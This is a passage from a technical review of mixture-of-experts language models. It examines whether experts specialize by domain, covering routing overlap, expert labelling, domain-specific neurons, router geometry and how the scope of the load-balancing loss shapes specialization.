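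Jaccard similarity measures how much the top k experts of two domains overlap. It is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of eight that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78. The mean across pairs of domains was about 0.87 in all three models, which for OLMoE means roughly 7.5 shared experts out of eight. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one expert on average and score about 0.07.

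In the nine layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight, the committees have two to five experts each and receive up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight. They conclude that a fixed core of experts handles reasoning and grammar in every domain, while experts outside that core handle domain knowledge. They base these roles on a case study of individual tokens, in which words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts.

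The choice of the last token could explain much of the overlap. MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:" after the list of options. In that format, the last token and the model's immediate task, producing a letter, are the same in every domain. A router could send the words of a chemistry question to chemistry experts and still route the final colon the same way in chemistry and law. Wang, Xu and colleagues do not print their prompt, so it is unconfirmed whether all their inputs ended this way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that committees may reflect syntax that the benchmark questions share.

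Load balancing also makes it less plausible that a committee of experts dominates for all tokens. If four of 64 experts regularly handled most of the work at every position in a text, the load would be extremely uneven, and a load-balancing loss penalizes that. A committee could dominate only the last position while the overall load stayed even.

### The Gini coefficient and the committee's share

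Wang, Xu and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to show that a few experts carry most of the weight. It is 0 if all experts carry the same weight and approaches 1 if a single expert in a large pool carries everything. If cᵢ is the average weight of expert i over all domains, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |c_i - c_j|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

Suppose the router picks the same k experts for every prompt and gives each a weight of 1/k. A picked and an unpicked expert then differ by 1/k, and all other differences are 0. There are 2k(N − k) ordered pairs of one picked and one unpicked expert, so the top of the fraction is 2(N − k). The weights sum to 1, which makes the bottom 2N, and the result is

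$$G = \frac{2(N-k)}{2N} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

| Model | Experts picked | Gini with the same k experts, equally weighted | Reported Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The reported values are only 0.009 to 0.021 higher. A high Gini coefficient therefore adds little to the finding that prompts from different domains use nearly the same k experts at the recorded position. It is evidence against fully separate domain experts, because if nine domains each used their own six experts equally, 54 of DeepSeek's 64 experts would share the weight and the coefficient would be only 0.16.

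Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret Qwen's higher coefficient as a sign that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominance of a small group. But the formula would rank the models in the same order even if none of the picked experts dominated the others, because Qwen's router picks a smaller fraction of its pool.

The paper's counts of experts in use suggest that its calculation may include only the experts picked for each token, although it describes a softmax over all experts. OLMoE picks 8 of 64 experts per token, or 12.5 percent, and 12 to 20 percent were in use, depending on the layer. DeepSeek picks 6 of 64, or 9.4 percent, and its lowest figure was 9 percent. Some layers thus seem to have used almost exactly k experts, the number picked per token, across all the domains. Either identical final tokens or a step that discarded everything outside each domain's top k before averaging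 would explain this.

The committee's share of the weight should also be compared with a baseline. DeepSeek's router picks six experts, so any four that it always picks would carry 4/6 of the weight, or 66.7 percent, if the weights were equal. The headline figure of 70.5 percent is for a committee of four. Qwen's largest committee has five members and carries 67.0 percent, compared with 5/8, or 62.5 percent, if the weights were equal.

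The abstract of *The Illusion of Specialization* says the committee consistently carries the majority of the routing weight, but in the full results it does so in only 15 of 90 layers: none of OLMoE's 16, ten of DeepSeek's 26 and five of Qwen's 48. The committee is a single expert in 21 layers. These figures understate how much the domains share, because the selection rule drops experts that appear in every domain but rank worse than another candidate. In layer 3 of DeepSeek, for example, all nine domains have the same top six experts, but only four of them are in the committee.

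At layer 11 of the same model, three experts appear in the top six for all nine domains, and six others appear for between one and seven. About half of the places at that layer therefore change with the domain, even at the last token. (The table with these details also lists average weights above 0.9 for several experts in one layer. Softmax weights sum to 1 across a layer, so these must be some other quantity.)

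Committee membership also depends on how many experts the router picks. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original committee members remained. With 12 or 16 experts, fewer than 30 percent did. They acknowledge that the committee partly reorganizes, which fits poorly with the idea of a fixed core that the model always depends on.

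### Committees on ordinary web text

To check whether the result depends on exam questions, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples, each at most 512 tokens long, from C4, a corpus of web pages. The samples came from ten languages in four groups: European, Asian, Middle Eastern (Arabic only), and a group containing English and Russian. Web pages don't end with a common instruction, so a shared "Answer:" cannot explain the overlap.

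Wang, Xu and colleagues report results for 14 of the model's 26 layers. The committees in these layers have one to four members and carry 12.4 to 66.3 percent of the weight, with more than half in three layers. Some experts are therefore among the top six for every language group, even when the text is not in an exam format. But the test compares languages rather than subjects, so it cannot show whether medical and legal web pages use the same experts. They also give no Jaccard similarity for C4 to compare with the 0.87 on MMLU.

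The committee members differ between the two corpora. Across the 14 layers, the C4 committees have 28 members in total, and only eight are also in the MMLU committee at the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one, so the overlap is greater than chance, but in six layers the two committees have no member in common. A committee that is stable across domains within one benchmark can therefore change when the kind of text changes.

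### Why the studies disagree

Muennighoff and colleagues found strong domain specialization in OLMoE-1B-7B, while Wang, Xu and colleagues found that it uses nearly the same experts across domains. Both studied the same model, so the disagreement must come from the method. Muennighoff and colleagues counted tokens throughout long texts from sources such as arXiv and GitHub. Wang, Xu and colleagues mostly measured routing at one position in short questions that all have the same format. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reported that MMLU inputs are under 100 tokens long and found that a model's routing while it processes a prompt does not predict its routing while it generates the answer.

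The choice of corpus can also inflate apparent specialization by domain, because sources such as GitHub and arXiv differ in notation as well as subject. MMLU isolates subject matter better by holding the format constant and varying the subject, but recording only the last token loses most of that advantage. A fairer test would record every token of texts that share a format and differ in subject, then compare the routing of the same vocabulary entries across them.

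A study that looks at one depth, or averages over all of them, can also miss patterns that vary with depth. Chen and colleagues found the most language-exclusive experts at the two ends of the network, while Olson and colleagues measured the largest effect of word sense in the middle. The choice of baseline matters too. An overlap of seven experts in eight is far above chance, but the remaining one in eight may depend on the domain in each of dozens of layers.

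The number of experts is another possible cause, as Olson and colleagues suggested, but the evidence is mixed. Experts in GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 per layer, showed little preference for particular sources in the Pile, while those in the small ReLU-routed model showed clear preferences with only eight.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that Mixtral's experts specialize weakly because of sparse upcycling, in which the experts start as copies of part of a dense model. This is plausible because the router initially has no basis for separating domains when the experts are identical. But the ordinary eight-expert model in *ReMoE* also had nearly uniform routing, and its experts did not start as copies. Weak specialization can therefore arise without upcycling, and determining whether upcycling caused it in Mixtral would require training the same architecture with and without upcycling.

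## What a single expert computes

Routing counts record which tokens an expert receives but not what it does with them. Three studies from 2026 examine experts more closely and describe them variously as specialists in narrow tasks, bundles of unrelated topics, and mixtures of neurons that serve different domains.

### Neurons that respond to one concept

Each entry of the intermediate vector inside an expert is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. An expert in OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 neurons. In ordinary transformers, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to say what each one does.

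Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons inside experts are easier to interpret. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six ordinary ones on 58 concepts, such as auxiliary verbs, LaTeX superscripts, function definitions in code and digit-only tokens. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect the concept from only the k neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples. If a probe succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

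Probes using one neuron from an expert often came close to a perfect F1 score, while probes on ordinary feed-forward layers did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than OLMo-7B, a related model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

The comparison favours experts, though. Herbst and colleagues report the best result for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 95 percent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that labelled every token as an example would have an F1 of 0.97. None of the 58 concepts is a subject like medicine or law, so the probes provide no evidence about experts for such subjects.

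### Labels for whole experts

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues next ran 2 million tokens from the Pile through each model, in 32-token snippets, and looked for where each expert changed the hidden state most. They measured this by the length of the expert's weighted output, pᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, rather than by the router's weight alone, because an expert can run and still return a vector close to zero.

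For each expert, the researchers took the 40 snippets with the largest changes. A language model received 20 of them, along with the tokens that the expert promoted there, and generated a one-sentence label. The researchers found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token scores. A second language model then received the label and 20 other snippets, ten from the same expert and ten from other experts in the layer, and classified which ones fitted the label.

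Researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

| Model and layer | What the expert does, according to its label and examples |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continues chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues patents and legal citations |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Predicts the rules and statistics of role-playing games |
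| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Completes Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad domains or simple token processing. The examples are more mixed, since they include both operations, such as closing a bracket, and subjects, such as patents and role-playing games, though these subjects are much narrower than law or entertainment.

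A label can also name a domain that the expert does not specialize in. The label for one expert in layer 24 of Qwen3 described philosophical, legal or logical propositions, and it scored only 0.30. The expert was active in explanations of every kind, including everyday and technical ones. The language model chose the wrong label because of a few examples that mentioned Murphy's law and Socrates.

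### Do the labels predict an expert's influence?

To check the labels against the model's predictions, Herbst and colleagues randomly picked ten experts in each of three OLMoE layers. A language model wrote 20 sentences for each expert from its label alone. One sentence contains "the elephant in the room", where the expert should act on "the" and promote "room". The final hidden state is the sum of contributions from all the model's components, so they could estimate how much each expert added to the score of "room".

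The router consistently picked the expert for sentences that matched its label, which is stronger evidence than the other two results. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer, but any expert that runs and has a positive effect meets that test, because OLMoE runs only eight of 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80 percent of cases, which is no better than chance, since with an even load it leaves each expert out for 87.5 percent of tokens.

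This method also measures only an expert's direct effect on the prediction. Later layers may cancel that effect, and other experts might produce it if this one were missing. The labels are therefore evidence that an expert has a specialized function, but not that the model needs that expert to perform it. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking the labels by removing experts.

### Separate scores for input and output

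Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. For each expert they compared P, the distribution of its tokens over the clusters, with Q, the average distribution for the layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

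The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two share no clusters. For example, if closing brackets make up 1 percent of the layer's average and 50 percent of one expert's tokens, and the rest of that expert's tokens follow the average, the expert scores 0.28.

The routing score uses the tokens that the expert receives, and the functional score uses the tokens that it promotes. The researchers subtract from each score what an unspecialized expert would get by chance with the same number of tokens.

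| OLMoE expert | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX bracket closer | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The expert that closes brackets receives variables, commands and punctuation of many kinds, but promotes a small set of closing symbols. The expert for names, by contrast, receives distinctive input and promotes varied word fragments.

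The routing score measures only which vocabulary entries an expert receives, so routing may still depend on the subject when the score is low. The role-playing expert scores low because it receives mostly "and", "of" and "into", but it receives them in texts about games. Counting its tokens by source could still show a strong routing preference.

The functional scores rise sharply in OLMoE's late layers and are highest with 5,000 clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence against broad domain experts, which they expect to score high with ten clusters. The argument is weak because splitting clusters into smaller ones can't lower the divergence, so nearly any expert, including a medical one, would score higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. The ten clusters also may not correspond to subjects. The only example the paper gives of one is a cluster of word stems such as "analys"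 and "correl", and a medical expert might not stand out in such clusters.

### Unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must cover several. They propose that an expert's topics have little in common, and call this superposed specialization. If experts specialized by domain instead, one might cover anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

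They used sparse autoencoders to identify the topics. In OLMoE, a token's hidden state is 2,048 numbers, each mixing many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the hidden state by adding up a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. For OLMoE the dictionary has 32,768 features, and only 32 are active for any token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to match something recognizable, such as words for injuries, and a language model can describe it from the texts in which it is active.

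For each expert, Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature helps the expert reach the router's top k, and kept the 20 features that best distinguish tokens sent to that expert. They sorted the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters the 20 features fell into. An expert with a single topic would have a count of 1. If the features were random and the clusters equally large, the expected count would be

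$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they cover far more than a single topic.

One expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B has a mix of features, including words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), code and scientific notation, the final pieces of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Another expert's description includes both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

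The cluster count is good evidence against experts with one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against experts that serve mainly one broad domain. An expert with ten features in one medical cluster and ten more scattered over ten other clusters would have a count of 11, although half of its features concern medicine. Medicine might also occupy several of the 50 clusters, since they cover all kinds of text, so even an expert devoted entirely to medicine could have a count above 1.

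### The interference argument

Lasy and colleagues explain the mixture with an argument first made about neurons. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if concepts share neurons, but concepts that occur together then interfere with each other.

Suppose a neuron in an expert responds to both injuries and diodes. A hospital report is likely to mention only injuries, so a high activation there has one plausible meaning. If the neuron responded to injuries and medication, which often appear in the same text, the activation would be ambiguous. An expert can therefore reuse its neurons with less ambiguity if its topics rarely occur together, and training might favour a router that sends it dissimilar topics. The expert would then in effect hold several separate computations, only one of which matters at a time.

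The argument is plausible, but Lasy and colleagues do not test it directly. It is also hard to square with the probing results of Herbst and colleagues, because if most of an expert's neurons already track one concept each, there is less interference to avoid. Lasy and colleagues point out that each neuron could be specific while the expert as a whole serves many topics. However, related topics can share useful computations, which favors grouping them in one expert and may explain why the experts' features were more closely related than expected by chance.

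### The same labelling method under a stricter test

Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions of experts, based on 45 features per expert, and compared them with labels produced by Herbst and colleagues' method. A language model used each description or label to judge whether the expert was active in a passage with some tokens marked. A simpler baseline, without a language model, predicted that the expert was active whenever a marked token was among the 100 tokens most often routed to that expert.

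| Basis of the prediction | OLMoE-1B-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that predict routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Largest changes to the hidden state (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.342 | 0.299 |

The values are F1 scores, and they are far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the two evaluations are not comparable. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a judge that always answered yes would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same judge would score 0.26. They also told the judge to reject superficial matches.

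The choice of positive examples matters more for judging what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on the snippets where the expert had its largest effects. If tokens are spread evenly across experts, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label is based on the 40 most extreme snippets. Lasy and colleagues tested labels on any passage containing a token routed to the expert, and the labels of 19 percent of OLMoE's experts scored zero. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects correctly without describing what it does on most of its tokens.

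### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for domains at the level of neurons. They scored the importance of neuron i in expert e for a domain's text, D, as

$$I_i^e(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

Here p is the router's weight for the expert on token t (zero if the expert does not run), a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector the neuron adds to the expert's output per unit of activation. For example, a neuron might have a w of length 3 and run on two tokens, with router weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and activations of 4 and 5. The products of p and a are 2 and 1, so the neuron's importance is √5 × 3, or about 6.7. The score measures how much a neuron contributes, not whether that contribution is useful, so Zhou and colleagues also ran removal experiments.

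They applied it to six models and nine groups of documents. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of open-ended text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only open-ended text. They split each group in half and, for each half, selected the most important neurons in every layer.

With the top 6.25 percent of neurons selected, two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. Two different groups shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with 6.25 percent expected by chance. In OLMoE, where each set has 4,096 neurons per layer, that is about 3,040 shared neurons within a group, 970 between groups and 256 by chance.

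Groups that use the same expert rely partly on different neurons within it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether groups have different neurons merely because the router sends them to different experts. They calculated how much two groups' neurons would overlap if each expert's neurons had the same order of importance for every group, so that only the number of neurons per expert varied. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the calculated overlap was 28.9 percent, while the actual overlap was 16.3 percent.

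Differences in vocabulary don't explain most of the pattern either. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 vocabulary entries that occur in every group, the gap between same-group and cross-group overlap was still 74 to 91 percent as large. This agrees with the earlier evidence that context changes how a model processes the same token.

The format of the text also matters. The next table gives the overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged over four selection sizes from 1 to 12.5 percent of neurons.

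| Texts compared | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, same format | 61% | 67% |
| Different subjects, same format | 13% | 18% |

Open-ended and multiple-choice texts on the same subject share 35 percent of the neurons that matter for them. Subject has more influence than format on which neurons matter, but a set of "medical neurons" chosen on exam questions would miss most of those that matter in open-ended medical text. "Subject" is a loose term here, because one of the four is a language and the mathematics questions include some on science.

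### How domain neurons relate to routing

Zhou and colleagues then asked which experts hold these neurons. They kept only the neurons found in a single group's set, which made up 28 to 40 percent of a typical set. They called an expert enriched for a group if it held significantly more of that group's exclusive neurons than expected from its total number of exclusive neurons. They identified the enriched experts on half of the documents and measured routing on the other half.

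| Model | Enriched experts, share of all | Exclusive neurons they hold | Router's choices, own group | Router's choices, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 83.1% | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 83.0% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 83.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 83.3% | 35.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23.3% | 66.4% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
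| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.5% | 72.4% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about a sixth of the experts hold most of a group's exclusive neurons. These experts account for 40 percent of the router's choices on that group's text and 14 percent on other text. They are clearly favored for one domain but not exclusive to it, which is why earlier studies found domain preferences in routing but no sharp boundaries between experts.

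Across all experts, enrichment and routing preference had a median rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model. Part of this correlation arises because importance is summed over tokens, so an expert that receives more medical tokens will tend to have more important medical neurons. When Zhou and colleagues divided out the number of tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. The router therefore tends to favour experts whose neurons contribute more per token to the domain, but the link is modest.

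### Whether the accounts conflict, and what they imply for deleting experts

The three studies' descriptions could all be true of the same expert, because each study examined something different. Herbst and colleagues looked at an expert's largest outputs, Lasy and colleagues at the features that lead the router to choose it, and Zhou and colleagues at the neurons inside it. For example, an expert could produce its largest outputs on text about role-playing games, produce smaller outputs on a dozen other topics, and use partly different neurons for each topic.

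They do conflict over whether one sentence can sum up an expert's work. The stricter test of the labels suggests that it usually can't for ordinary tokens. It is also unclear whether an expert performs one operation on unrelated topics or a separate operation for each. Injuries and diodes, for example, might go to the same expert because both involve completing a rare technical word. Lasy and colleagues leave this question open. Zhou and colleagues found that domains use different neurons within an expert, which points towards separate operations, but their domains are much broader than these topics.

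The accounts lead to different expectations about deleting whole experts. If experts are task specialists, deleting the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX might cause LaTeX errors in both physics and economics but leave the model's knowledge of those subjects intact. Removing the model's knowledge of medicine would require finding the experts that handle its many small tasks, and some of those tasks are also part of other subjects.

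If an expert serves several unrelated topics, deleting it would damage parts of each. Deleting the expert for injuries, code, brand names and diodes would remove only a small part of the model's ability in medicine, and would also affect electronics. A researcher who tested the model only on medicine and law could miss the harm to electronics and wrongly conclude that the deletion was selective.

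A rough estimate from Zhou and colleagues' figures is that deleting the experts enriched for one group would displace 40 percent of the router's choices on that group's text in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 14 percent on other text. In Qwen1.5-MoE the figures are 27 and 23 percent, so the deletion would hardly be selective. However, the model may keep a capability even when the router's choices are displaced, because another expert may be able to do the same work. Zhou and colleagues aim to save memory while preserving several domains at once. They prune individual neurons instead of whole experts, because the neurons that matter to a domain are spread across experts.

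## How hidden states and load balancing shape routing

The router is a linear function of the hidden state, so which tokens an expert receives depends on how the model represents text internally. Load balancing then limits how the router can assign those tokens. It can penalize domain experts heavily or not at all, depending on how much text it covers at a time.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

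If R is the matrix of router weights, the scores of two tokens with hidden states x and x′ differ by R(x − x′). A fixed matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, so a small difference between hidden states gives a small difference between scores. Wang and colleagues argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that this explains expert specialization, since text from different domains goes to different experts because its hidden states differ.

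Their Proposition 1 refines the bound. The hidden states in a trained model lie mostly along a limited number of directions. If Π is the projection onto the r most important of these, then

$$\lVert R(x-x')\rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x-x')\rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(x-x')\rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. The first term on the right multiplies the distance between the hidden states along the main directions by ‖RΠ‖, the largest factor by which the router can scale a difference along those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small. The proof splits x − x′ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

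The proposition holds for any matrix, even a random one, so it can't be used to infer what training does to a router. It also applies only to the router's scores, not to which experts the router selects. The four-expert router from the first section gives the hidden state (1, 1.05) the scores 2, 0.525, 0.475 and −1, and gives (1, 0.95) the scores 2, 0.475, 0.525 and −1. Although the hidden states are nearly identical, the first token goes to experts 1 and 2 and the second goes to experts 1 and 3.

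Near-ties like this are common in real models. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens.

Different hidden states can get the same scores, so the converse of the proposition is false. OLMoE-1B-7B's router reduces the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state to 64 scores. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the ranking. At most 63 dimensions of the hidden state can therefore affect the choice of experts, leaving at least 1,985 that have no influence on it. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) separates the part of the hidden state that affects the router's scores from the part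 that does not, and notes that the chosen experts receive both.

Wang and colleagues compared the hidden states and scores of every pair of tokens in 16 sequences of web text, using the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in all five models. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that similar expert use also requires similar hidden states.

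They found a similar pattern for whole passages when they compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 of mathematical text. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different datasets tended to have less similar hidden states. This is a plausible explanation for the routing differences between domains in earlier studies. A domain gets its own experts only if its hidden states differ from those of other domains in directions that affect the router's output.

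The router may matter less to routing than the hidden states. *Self-Routing* (2026) cites earlier work in which a fixed random matrix replaced the learned router, and the model still routed effectively because its hidden states adapted to the matrix.

### The same question can use different experts

Wang and colleagues tested whether a text's subject predicts which experts process it, as it might if hidden states determine routing. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition through three mixture-of-experts models, comparing texts only within the same model. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that received 80 percent of the router's choices, then measured the overlap between sets by Jaccard similarity.

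Routing for two models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60 percent. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between its repeated solutions to the same problem. The style of the model that wrote the text therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does.

The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret without these comparisons. Two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would also overlap by 60 percent, and sets that cover 80 percent of the router's choices may well be that large. The test does not show that routing ignores domains, because all the problems are mathematical. It also does not conflict with Proposition 1, because solutions worded differently have different hidden states.

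Routing can also change between a prompt and its answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model, three kinds of paired requests: two concepts to explain in the same style, one concept to explain in plain or mathematical language, and competition problems to solve in different languages. Within each pair, expert use was nearly identical while the model read the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge. Although these are only a few examples, they show that routing on a prompt can be a poor predictor of routing on the answer.

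GPT-OSS-20B is a more extreme case. In its later layers, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts until the model began to answer. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on text that included answers.

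Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because the model begins every answer with the same few tokens, which the late layers already prepare while processing the prompt. This hypothesis fits their finding that removing the chat formatting reduces the effect. The same mechanism might contribute to the standing committee, which its discoverers mostly measured at the last token of exam questions.

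### How the load-balancing loss works

The hidden states explain which tokens the router can treat alike. The load-balancing loss affects whether it may send them all to the same expert. For a layer with N experts, the usual form is

$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here fᵢ is the share of the router's choices that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax probability of expert i over the same tokens. Training treats fᵢ as fixed and lowers the loss by changing the probabilities. A small increase in Pᵢ raises the loss by N·fᵢ times that amount, so the loss moves probability away from the busiest experts.

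Take four experts and a router that picks one per token and is almost certain of every choice, so that P equals f.

| Text covered by the loss | Routing | Shares of the four experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | All to expert 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Code only | Evenly over all experts | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 |
| Code and law | One expert per domain | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Code, law, medicine and fiction | One expert per domain | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 |

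A dedicated code expert gets the maximum penalty when the load-balancing loss covers only code, but no penalty when the loss covers four domains in equal amounts. In the second case, every expert receives the same share of tokens, so moving probability from one expert to another leaves the loss unchanged.

This matters because developers divide each training batch among many processors. If each of four processors holds text from one domain and calculates its own loss, each gets 4, so the average is 4. With the same model, text and routing, the loss is 1 if the processors combine their counts first.

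The penalty falls quickly as the loss covers more text. Suppose there are N equally common domains, each with its own expert, and the loss covers B sequences drawn at random, each from a single domain. Each share fᵢ has a mean of 1/N and a variance of (1/N)(1 − 1/N)/B. The expected value of fᵢ² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = N\cdot N\left(\frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{(1/N)(1-1/N)}{B}\right) = 1 + \frac{N-1}{B}$$

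With four domains, the expected balancing loss is 4 when computed over one sequence, 1.75 over four and 1.02 over 128. The model can therefore keep a separate expert for each domain when the balancing covers many sequences, but not easily when it covers only a few.

The example depends on the router being confident. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) show in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that a loss of 1 doesn't prove the load is balanced, because if the average probabilities are uniform, the loss is 1 whatever the counts are.

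The load-balancing loss can even fall below 1. In their example with two experts and six tokens, the router gives two tokens probabilities of 1 for the first expert and 0 for the second, and gives the other four 0.4 and 0.6. The experts receive a third and two thirds of the tokens, but their average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss is 14/15. In one of their training runs, the loss fell while the actual imbalance grew, so although the formula encourages balance, it does not guarantee it.

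### Balancing over more sequences

The arithmetic suggests that balancing over a larger and more varied set of text should allow more domain specialization. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demons in the Detail* by training models that differed in how many sequences the balancing covered. Common training software calculates the balancing loss separately on each processor, which may hold only a few sequences, often from a single domain. Their global-batch method combines the expert counts across processors before calculating the loss. This requires little communication, because each processor shares only one number per expert.

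After training with the standard method, the 3.4-billion-parameter model's experts had similar selection frequencies on code, mathematics and English literature, and no frequency exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, and the frequencies differed clearly between domains. Chinese, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their most-used experts, while code used mostly different ones.

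The models also predicted text better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower values are better.

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
| 15 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

A larger sample also gives a more accurate estimate of each expert's load, which could have improved training. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues calculated the load from only as many tokens as one processor would hold, sampled at random from the whole batch. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full global balancing. The benefit therefore comes from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. They report only performance for this control, so it does not directly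 show that variety caused the domain specialization.

Weakening the loss did not have the same effect as balancing over more sequences. With balancing over four sequences, cutting the loss's weight to an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. In a longer experiment with the smallest model, switching from two sequences to 512 after a tenth of training lowered the final perplexity from 7.383 to 7.283, while balancing over 512 from the start gave 7.199. The researchers infer that routing settles early in training.

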